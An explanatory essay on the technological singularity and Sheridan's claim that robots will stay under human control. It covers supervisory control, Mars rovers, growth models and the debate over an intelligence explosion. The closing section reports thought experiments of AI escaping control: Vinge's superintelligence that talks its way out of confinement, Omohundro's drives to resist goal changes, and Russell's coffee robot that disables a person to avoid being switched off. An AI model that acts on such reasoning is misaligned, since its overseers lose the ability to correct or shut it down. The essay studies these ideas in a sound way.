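# The Technological Singularity and the Claim That Robots Will Remain Under Human Control

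## What the two claims say

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange for humans to predict or direct. Most people who expect a singularity think it will come through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines and each generation speeds up the next. The loop would end in superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity thesis is that machines could set off this loop and end up acting without human direction.

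The other claim is that essentially all robots will be controlled by humans for the foreseeable future. It is a single sentence in *Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016), a short review of how people work with robots. Thomas B. Sheridan is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spent half a century on the theory of how people control machines at a distance.

The two claims look like opposites, but how much they conflict depends on what "controlled" means. The engineers define the word more exactly than people do in everyday speech.

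### The singularity thesis

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in 1983 and again in a widely read 1993 article, stressing how little people could foresee about a world run by minds greater than theirs. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, extrapolated from long-run trends in technology to predict in 2005 that human-level AI would come by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

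These versions partly conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates present trends past the arrival of superhuman minds, which conflicts with both Good's sudden upswing and Vinge's point that nobody can predict that far ahead. But Kurzweil, Good and Vinge all make superintelligence the trigger, and superintelligence does not require a body. Designing a better machine is intellectual work, which an AI agent (a software system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps) could in principle do from inside a data centre.

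### Sheridan and the problem of distance

During the Korean War, Sheridan served as an officer at a US Air Force medical laboratory in Ohio, where he was a test subject on centrifuges and ejection seats. He recalls in the *Fellow Profile* of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that this left him fascinated with how humans and machines interact. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 1959, taking psychology courses at Harvard as part of it, and later ran MIT's Human-Machine Systems Lab. MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship* gives his title at MIT as professor of engineering and applied psychology. He is best known for his work on supervisory control, which he began in the 1960s, and for a ten-level scale of automation that he and William Verplank published in 1978.

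In Sheridan's field, a robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world under computer or remote human control. A teleoperator is a remote machine that a person steers by continuous movements. A telerobot is a remote machine that carries out parts of a task by itself while a person intermittently monitors and reprograms it. "Robot" is the broadest of these terms and includes machines with no independence. Sheridan's 2016 review starts its history of robots with mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements, so some of the robots in his claim are under human control because of how they work.

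Those arms date from about 1945. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research needs for space, describes how Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built linkages that let an operator outside a shielded cell handle radioactive material inside it. Motors and closed-circuit television soon replaced the tapes and cables, so the operator could be any distance away. At long distances, the time signals took to travel became a new difficulty.

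Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much a delay lengthened a simple handling task. They found that in some circumstances they could predict the time needed under delay from measures of performance that did not depend on the delay. This may be because an operator who keeps moving while the picture lags will overcorrect, so a careful operator makes a small move, stops, waits for the picture to catch up, and moves again. If the task takes a time T without delay and the operator stops N times, each stop adding a round-trip delay d, the total time is roughly T + N × d.

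For the Moon, d is about two and a half seconds, which is tedious but bearable. At much greater distances, the second term is far larger than the first. William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed to address this by putting a computer at the far end that could make limited decisions but would be "supervised from home base".

### Who closes the loop

Any machine that adjusts to its surroundings runs on a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing the current state, comparing it with the desired state, and acting to reduce the difference. Closing the loop means linking the sensing back to the acting. In principle, either a person or a computer can do this, and the three basic arrangements differ in which one does.

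Under manual control, a person observes the result of each movement and adjusts the next one. The operator of a remotely controlled machine watches a screen, judges how far the gripper is from the bolt, moves it with a joystick, and judges the distance again. The machine supplies reach and strength, but the work stops if the operator lets go of the joystick.

Supervisory control has two loops, a fast one inside a slow one. The standard definition comes from a workshop that Sheridan chaired for the US National Research Council. In the strict sense that Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave the term, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the loop through its own sensors and motors. The person closes the slow outer loop,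 which has five steps:

1. planning what the machine should do, including any subgoals;
2. instructing the computer;
3. monitoring the work and making small adjustments;
4. intervening when the automatic control is not good enough;
5. learning from the result, so as to plan better.

Small adjustments are frequent, new instructions less frequent, and revised plans less frequent still. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back with summaries. Much of the appeal is that one supervisor can look after many machines.

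Under supervisory control, the human gives up some knowledge of the system. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and cannot always tell what kind of help the computer is giving. They also allowed a broader sense of supervisory control, in which the computer translates a command into detailed movements without using feedback to correct them. Control with and without feedback may look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

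Under fully automatic control, the computer closes every control loop for as long as the machine runs. People built the machine and chose its goal beforehand, as they do with a thermostat, but nobody adjusts it during operation. The difference between automatic and supervisory control can be very small. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift whose doors close by themselves. If an attendant inside can press the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming, the same doors are under supervisory control, because a person can now override the machine. For the same reason, they concluded that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, since the human has to be able to set it new subgoals.

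Engineers who specialise in remote machines define the range more narrowly. In the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) puts direct control at one extreme and supervisory control at the other, which leaves fully automatic machines outside the field. Every machine in that range is under some human control, which may help explain why Sheridan's colleagues would find a sentence like his unremarkable.

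"Human control" can mean at least three things: direction, where people set the goals; supervision, where people watch and can step in; and correction, where people can reliably stop or change the machine. Under manual control, a person with a joystick exercises all three at once. Supervisory control separates them, so a machine can be under human control in one sense and hardly at all in another.

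### Driving on Mars

A Mars rover shows how this works in practice. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's rovers, gives the average distance to Mars as 225 million kilometres. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. The time varies with the positions of the planets, from roughly 4 to 24 minutes, according to R&D World, a research trade publication.

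A driver steering by joystick from the average distance would see a boulder twelve and a half minutes after the camera recorded it, and the command to brake would arrive twelve and a half minutes after that. Moving a little and then waiting for the next command would be safe but too slow to be practical, since the signals for ten stops would take more than four hours.

People send goals to the Perseverance rover, which does the driving itself. Human planners study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, then plot a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover follows the route using AutoNav, a driving system that detects hazards. It then sends the results back to Earth, and the planners start again. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, a paper on programming remote robots, describes Mars rovers as receiving a program every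 day for a full day of autonomy.

The fast loop therefore runs on Mars and the slow one on Earth. Of the three senses of control above, people clearly have direction. Their supervision is always out of date, because they see only what has already happened. Correction has to wait for the next transmission and may come too late. The rover Spirit sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, although its engineers could still send commands.

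The arrangement has still worked very well. NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, put the distance at 45.22 kilometres and credited AutoNav.

More recently, a machine has taken over part of the slow loop as well. For two drives in December 2025, JPL's engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, choose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first and 246 on the second. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People decided on the exercise, checked the plan and sent the commands, while software planned the route and drove it. This is still supervisory control by the 1984 definition, but with a good deal less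 human activity than the definition implies, since it lists planning as the supervisor's first job.

### Different subjects, no dates

The singularity thesis concerns intelligence in general, while Sheridan's sentence concerns machines with bodies. Both could be true, at least for a time, if software improved itself rapidly while every robot still had a human supervisor. Both could also be false, because robots could move out of human supervision gradually, one routine task at a time, without an intelligence explosion. A lift door, for example, runs unsupervised without superintelligence.

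The claims also differ in how many machines they concern. Sheridan's claim is about "essentially all" robots, so a handful of unsupervised ones would not refute it. Good's argument requires only one machine, the first that can design better machines than its designers can.

Neither claim specifies a date, though singularity writers have offered many. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, and Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way. These forecasts are additions to the thesis, so Good's argument was not refuted when his forecast proved wrong.

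Sheridan's "foreseeable future" is just as vague. In *Automation*, an undated essay, he wrote more boldly that automation "has not replaced people and never will". The 2016 wording is more careful. If a singularity is, in Vinge's terms, the point beyond which people cannot foresee events, then the foreseeable future ends there by definition, and Sheridan's claim does not cover what follows. On that reading, the two disagree largely about how near that point is and how much control people will still have when they reach it.

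### Two literatures

The two bodies of writing rarely address each other. The singularity thesis developed in AI forecasting, where mathematicians, inventors and futurists asked when machines would overtake people and what would follow. Sheridan's sentence comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, that field began with the design of displays and controls, moved on to treating the person and the machine as one control loop, and by the 1980s had turned to computers that do the controlling themselves. Its researchers study operators at work or in simulators to learn how to divide a job between person and computer and where errors occur.

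The two lines of work have had some contact. Sheridan and Ferrell presented a paper, *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, at one of the main AI conferences as early as 1969. In April 2016, Kurzweil's own website covered Sheridan's review. The Kurzweil Library's *Do you trust robots?* (2016) reported his doubt that the driver of a self-driving car would stay alert enough to take over in time, and his questions about robots in hospitals and about jobs. It left out the review's sentence saying that humans will go on controlling nearly all robots.

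## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of a paper about the brain, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which later writers often leave out when they quote him.

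Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how today's AI models work. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He also gave no reason to think that each improvement would be large or quick, or that the improvements would not get smaller, and most of the later debate is about these points.

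In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. This analogy does not give a rate. Vinge thought that greater-than-human intelligence might also come from large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology.

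He also described what would happen if he was wrong. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than computers, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

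1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so he was defending a much slower timeline than most singularity writers predicted. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

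Every line also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, such as people deciding against building AI+, governments banning it, or AI+ systems seeing no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Human control is itself a possible defeater, since people who can reliably stop the process may choose to do so. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore compatible with people staying in charge, provided they use their control to prevent the explosion.

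Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. This second argument is weaker because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, intelligence might evolve on hardly any planets, and intelligent beings would still find themselves on one where it had. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play a secondary role.

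The second premise depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for a method that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not give parents more intelligent children. Chalmers considered machine learning more promising, because researchers who had built a human-level system with a learning algorithm could probably improve the algorithm.

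*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that this step is a mistake. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but doubted that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. He observed that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech but no better at improving deep learning. People had made those improvements, with difficulty. This was a fair description of the systems of 2016, but it stops being an objection if AI systems start doing useful AI research.

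The third premise describes the explosion. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it can design one that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations the gain passes a hundredfold, which Chalmers suggested as a sample threshold for AI++. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for about that many generations.

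Chalmers later wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

### Three theses under one name

People who say they believe in the singularity may have any of three ideas in mind. Chalmers credits this classification to a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky associated each idea with one writer.

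Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up over time, in a pattern regular enough to extrapolate. This thesis, known as accelerating change, does not require machines that invent anything. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of progress approaching "some essential singularity", and Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary human progress in mind.

The unpredictable horizon is Vinge's thesis that people cannot foresee a world run by greater minds. He described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they seriously tried to extrapolate. The future could become unpredictable in this way even if greater minds arrived slowly, without any acceleration. The unpredictability could also be partial. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online collection, suggested that people might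 predict some of a superior mind's behaviour without understanding its thoughts, much as ants can cope with some of what humans do.

Of the three theses, Good's, which is self-improvement, bears most directly on Sheridan's claim because it is the only one in which people stop doing the inventing. It could be true without leading to dramatic change if each round of improvement took longer than the last.

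Evidence for one of these theses is often poor evidence for the others. Falling computer prices, for example, support the thesis of accelerating change but have little bearing on whether a machine could redesign itself. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) defined a singularity as the combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and concluded that some proposed "singularities" were implausible or incoherent. His definition is clear but demanding, because it requires all three.

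### Kurzweil's milestones

Much of Kurzweil's case for accelerating change rests on a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He listed milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first living things to the personal computer, and plotted the time between each one and the next. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a tenfold change, the points fall close to a straight line.

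The human-factors researchers de Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, numbered the milestones from 1 to 22 and fitted an exponential curve to the gaps. With time in millions of years and n for the number of the milestone, the curve is:

time to next event = 5290 × e^(−0.9128 × n)

Each gap is about 60% shorter than the one before, because e^(−0.9128) is about 0.4. The curve gives a gap of roughly 2.1 billion years after the first milestone (life), 6,000 years after the fifteenth (agriculture) and ten years after the twenty-second (the personal computer).

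If the pattern continued, the gaps after the personal computer would be ten years, then four, then 1.6, and so on, adding up to about 17 years. The curve would therefore put infinitely many milestones before about the end of the twentieth century. That did not happen, so the pattern must have broken down long before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. De Winter and Hancock used the curve to argue that technology now changes far faster than the human brain evolves, not to forecast a singularity.

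A more basic objection is that people choose more milestones from recent times because they know far more about the past century than about any particular million years of the Precambrian. The telephone and the personal computer each get an entry, while hundreds of millions of years of evolution may share one. This is enough to produce the straight line. If someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on, each gap will be 90% shorter than the last, whatever the events were.

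Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists of milestones compiled by different people and institutions, and found much the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he chose his milestones to fit, but a weaker answer to the charge of hindsight, because the other compilers were looking back from the same century. Technological change has probably sped up over the long run, since little changed in most thousand-year stretches of the Stone Age, but the chart is weak evidence for the rate and even weaker evidence for what comes next.

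### A simple growth model

The self-improvement thesis can do without a list of milestones. A one-line model captures most of what people disagree about:

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how strongly current intelligence affects further growth. If p is 0, smarter machines improve no faster than less intelligent ones. If p is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast in absolute terms, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

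Suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and that k is 0.1 a year, so growth begins at 10% a year whatever p is.

| p | Level after 10 years | Level after 20 years | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 180 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | 18 |

The three paths look alike at first. But when p is 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so the curve goes to infinity at year 20. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where the curve diverges is a singularity in the strict sense. Exponential growth, where p is exactly 1, never reaches a singularity. Walsh complained that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

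A real machine would run short of energy, materials or room for improvement before reaching infinity, and the model would stop applying. But with p at 1.5, the size of that limit makes little difference to when the machine reaches it, because the curve reaches a thousand times the starting level after 19.4 years and a million times after just under 20 years. The limit matters far more if it is low, or if p changes as the machine approaches it.

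Chalmers's thesis can be put in these terms. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes equally long to design, growth is exponential and p is 1. For p to exceed 1, the generations also have to get shorter. Chalmers described how that might happen by combining Good's argument with a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit within four years. Chalmers noted that physics would stop this process somewhere, but saw no reason to think it would stop near the human level.

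The dispute is over the value of p and how long that value lasts. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical side. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth rate. He points out that even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. In his view, claims of sustained growth faster than that are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence.

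He also warned against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. World population had been growing hyperbolically, and in 1960 a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that would make self-improvement stall. A 10% gain might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Walsh made the same point with larger numbers. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

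In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that shrinking steps can still add up without limit. He gave the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows past any number. The mathematics is correct, but the series grows so slowly that it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. The example shows that self-improvement could go on for ever, but not that it would be fast enough to count as an explosion.

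Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He argued that Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, yet helped to create the computer. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long process. He also objected that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done what he did. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers's thesis without much direct support, though they do not show that it is false.

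Thorstad found evidence against an intelligence explosion in the economics of research. He compared discovery to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into them. Thorstad argued that the decline comes from the problems themselves, so having machines do the research would not stop it.

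Falling productivity does not settle the value of p, however, because the amount of research effort also changes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated the two by proposing that intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If a machine that is twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort, p is 1 when recalcitrance is constant and lower when it rises. When recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, p is 2, and intelligence in Bostrom's worked example reaches infinity in eighteen months. He defended the assumption of falling recalcitrance by citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad objected that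 chip companies had achieved those doublings by greatly increasing their effort, which Bostrom's example treats as roughly constant.

The same chip figures can support either side. Over those 43 years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, it would have far outpaced the rising difficulty, and the doublings would have come faster and faster. In the growth model, this corresponds to a p of about 1.8.

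Suppose that effort had grown only in step with what the chips could achieve. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. Measured by performance, 21 doublings of the hardware amount to 21 equal steps, each taking more effort than the last, and p falls below 1.

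Much depends on whether doubling computing power yields twice as many researchers or the same researchers doing slightly better work. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author assumed by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. In an online discussion of the paper that centred on this question, one reader objected that running two copies of a system is not like hiring two people, because copies bring no new training or ideas. The reader added that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots.

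The co-author answered with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to take less and less talented ones. The reader accepted that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but not that thousands would.

Both may be right over different ranges, in which case p would start high and drop as the copies multiplied. That would still allow a burst of rapid progress. Davidson and his co-author distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

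### Bottlenecks and limits

An obstacle in one part of the process can hold up the rest. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Some stages of research are also hard to speed up. An AI researcher may think of a new training method in seconds and then wait weeks for a test run to finish. Better hardware requires people or machines to mine materials, build factories and supply them with electricity. Thorstad thinks all of these could get faster, but not thousands of times faster overnight.

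This objection works well against an explosion that takes hours or days, but less well against one that takes years, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. Machines that do research may also find ways round a bottleneck, for example by learning more from small experiments. Much of the slowest work is physical, so the pace of an explosion may depend partly on how well robots can do it. Even software that improves itself quickly would still depend on human construction workers for a while.

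Thorstad's other examples of physical limits come from chips. Transistors in the best circuits were already about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He reported that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end during the 2020s and that most of the others thought it had already ended. De Winter and Hancock disagreed, citing data in which transistor counts were still rising exponentially. Both views may be right, because the counts can keep rising while each increase gets more expensive. Even if Moore's law ends, better algorithms can still increase intelligence by getting more out of the same chips.

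Walsh's limits are more fundamental. No machine, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light or solve a problem that mathematicians have proved undecidable. For many solvable problems, the work also grows very quickly with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Yampolskiy replied that superintelligence does not require solving unsolvable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Walsh had acknowledged that much of AI relies on approximate methods, although he thought there were limits to how good these could be.

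Everyone in this debate accepts that there are limits to intelligence, but they disagree about where those limits are. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to produce a brain close to the maximum. Walsh agreed that there is no reason to put human intelligence at or near the limit, but saw equally little reason to think the limit must be far above us. Chalmers has the stronger argument, at least on speed. Signals travel far faster in electronic circuits than in nerves, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person.

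### Is intelligence one quantity?

The argument so far has treated intelligence as a number, and many people doubt that it is one. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, complained on the IEET website that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, which assumes that there is some scale for comparing their intelligence.

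Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive can depend on the scale used to measure it. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm of intelligence, so that each tenfold rise counts as one step. Chalmers accepted that some rescaled measure will almost always make his argument fail, but replied that the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Hyperbolic growth is harder to remove by rescaling, because if a quantity goes to infinity in year 20, its logarithm does too. Thorstad noted that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who equates intelligence with hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and then explain why the increase did not have more impressive results.

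A related worry is that speed is different from intelligence. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight, and Walsh likewise argued that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, which is true but not very persuasive. A better answer is that the explosion argument starts from a machine that, unlike a dog, can already do research as well as people can. Chalmers asked his readers to imagine one that achieves in a second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a machine would transform the world even if its individual thoughts were no cleverer than a physicist's.

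Chalmers's more general solution was to drop the word "intelligence". The argument needs only some self-amplifying ability, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with even more. His example is programming skill, though skill at AI research would be an even better one. This also answers Walsh's complaint that singularity writers treat human intelligence as a magic threshold. The relevant threshold is the point at which a system can improve on its own design, which might be below the level of an average human or well above it. Yampolskiy had earlier given a reason to suspect that it is above. People have had access to their own "source code", DNA, for some time and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

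Not every ability amplifies itself. After one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience suggested that a good enough teacher could train even better teachers, and so produce a "teaching explosion". The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers thought the likely flaw was the proportionality thesis, since a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how far the process can go. Engineers can rebuild a machine in ways that no teacher can rebuild a pupil, but whether that difference is big enough depends on p, which researchers have to measure because its value does not follow from Good's argument.

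Even an explosion in one ability might leave others behind. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle, and gave the example of a runaway increase in programming skill without a matching increase in the ability to solve social problems or wage war. Physical dexterity might also lag. An AI system could be superb at designing learning algorithms and still have no robot that can reliably thread a needle. Chalmers answered that a self-amplifying ability need not improve the others directly, so long as it brings the ability to build systems that have them. A machine that is very good at design would not have to be dexterous itself if it could design a better hand, although somebody would still have to make and test the hand.

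## Why smarter machines might act without human direction

An intelligence explosion would produce machines far more capable than people, but capability alone does not put a machine beyond human control. A chess program can beat every human player and still stop when its owner closes the program. To conclude that a machine with superior intelligence would be independent, one must also assume that it would do things people have not chosen and that people would be unable or unwilling to stop it.

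Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, relies on the machine to solve the control problem, and people could hardly trust its advice unless it were already docile. Good (1962) had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, which would replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict. Yet his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a sentence that, as Gizmodo observed, later writers almost always leave out.

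The simplest safeguard is the power switch. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

Vinge doubted that safeguards would hold. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, physically or with built-in rules, and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years of the prisoner's thinking takes about five minutes of the masters' time. He had little doubt that, given some years to think, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would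 favour unrestricted machines.

The house example makes a persuasive case that a smarter machine could escape, but it assumes that the machine would want to. Vinge also wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. That comparison is weaker, because rabbits did not design people or choose what people care about. He did allow that a machine might lack the motive. In *Technological Singularity*, a revised version of the article, Vinge (1993) suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

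### Goals that conflict with correction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even without predatory instincts, a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing that goal. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. For example, a machine that proves theorems and one that trades shares have different final goals, but both will achieve more if they are still running tomorrow.

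Bostrom later divided the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone will not make a machine kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. The most important of these for human control is keeping the final goal unchanged. For example, if engineers wanted a share-trading system to minimise pollution instead of maximising profit, the change would be very bad by the system's current goal, because it would stop making money.

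Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a toy example of this in a 2019 public argument among AI researchers, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best strategy includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

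Suppose coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, no coffee is worth 0, and the person has a 5% chance of switching the robot off. The robot scores 0.95 points on average if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it disables the person first. The table adds two complications that Russell's opponents raised.

| Conditions | Leave the person alone | Disable the person first |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling costs nothing and always works | 0.95 | 1 |
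| Disabling fails one time in five, and people then stop the robot | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The designers deduct 10 points for disabling anyone | 0.95 | −9 |

The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, so a robot that is not omnipotent would usually do better to leave them alone. This is true of weak machines, but the robot in the table chooses differently once its chance of failure drops below 5%, so this protection weakens as machines become more capable. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

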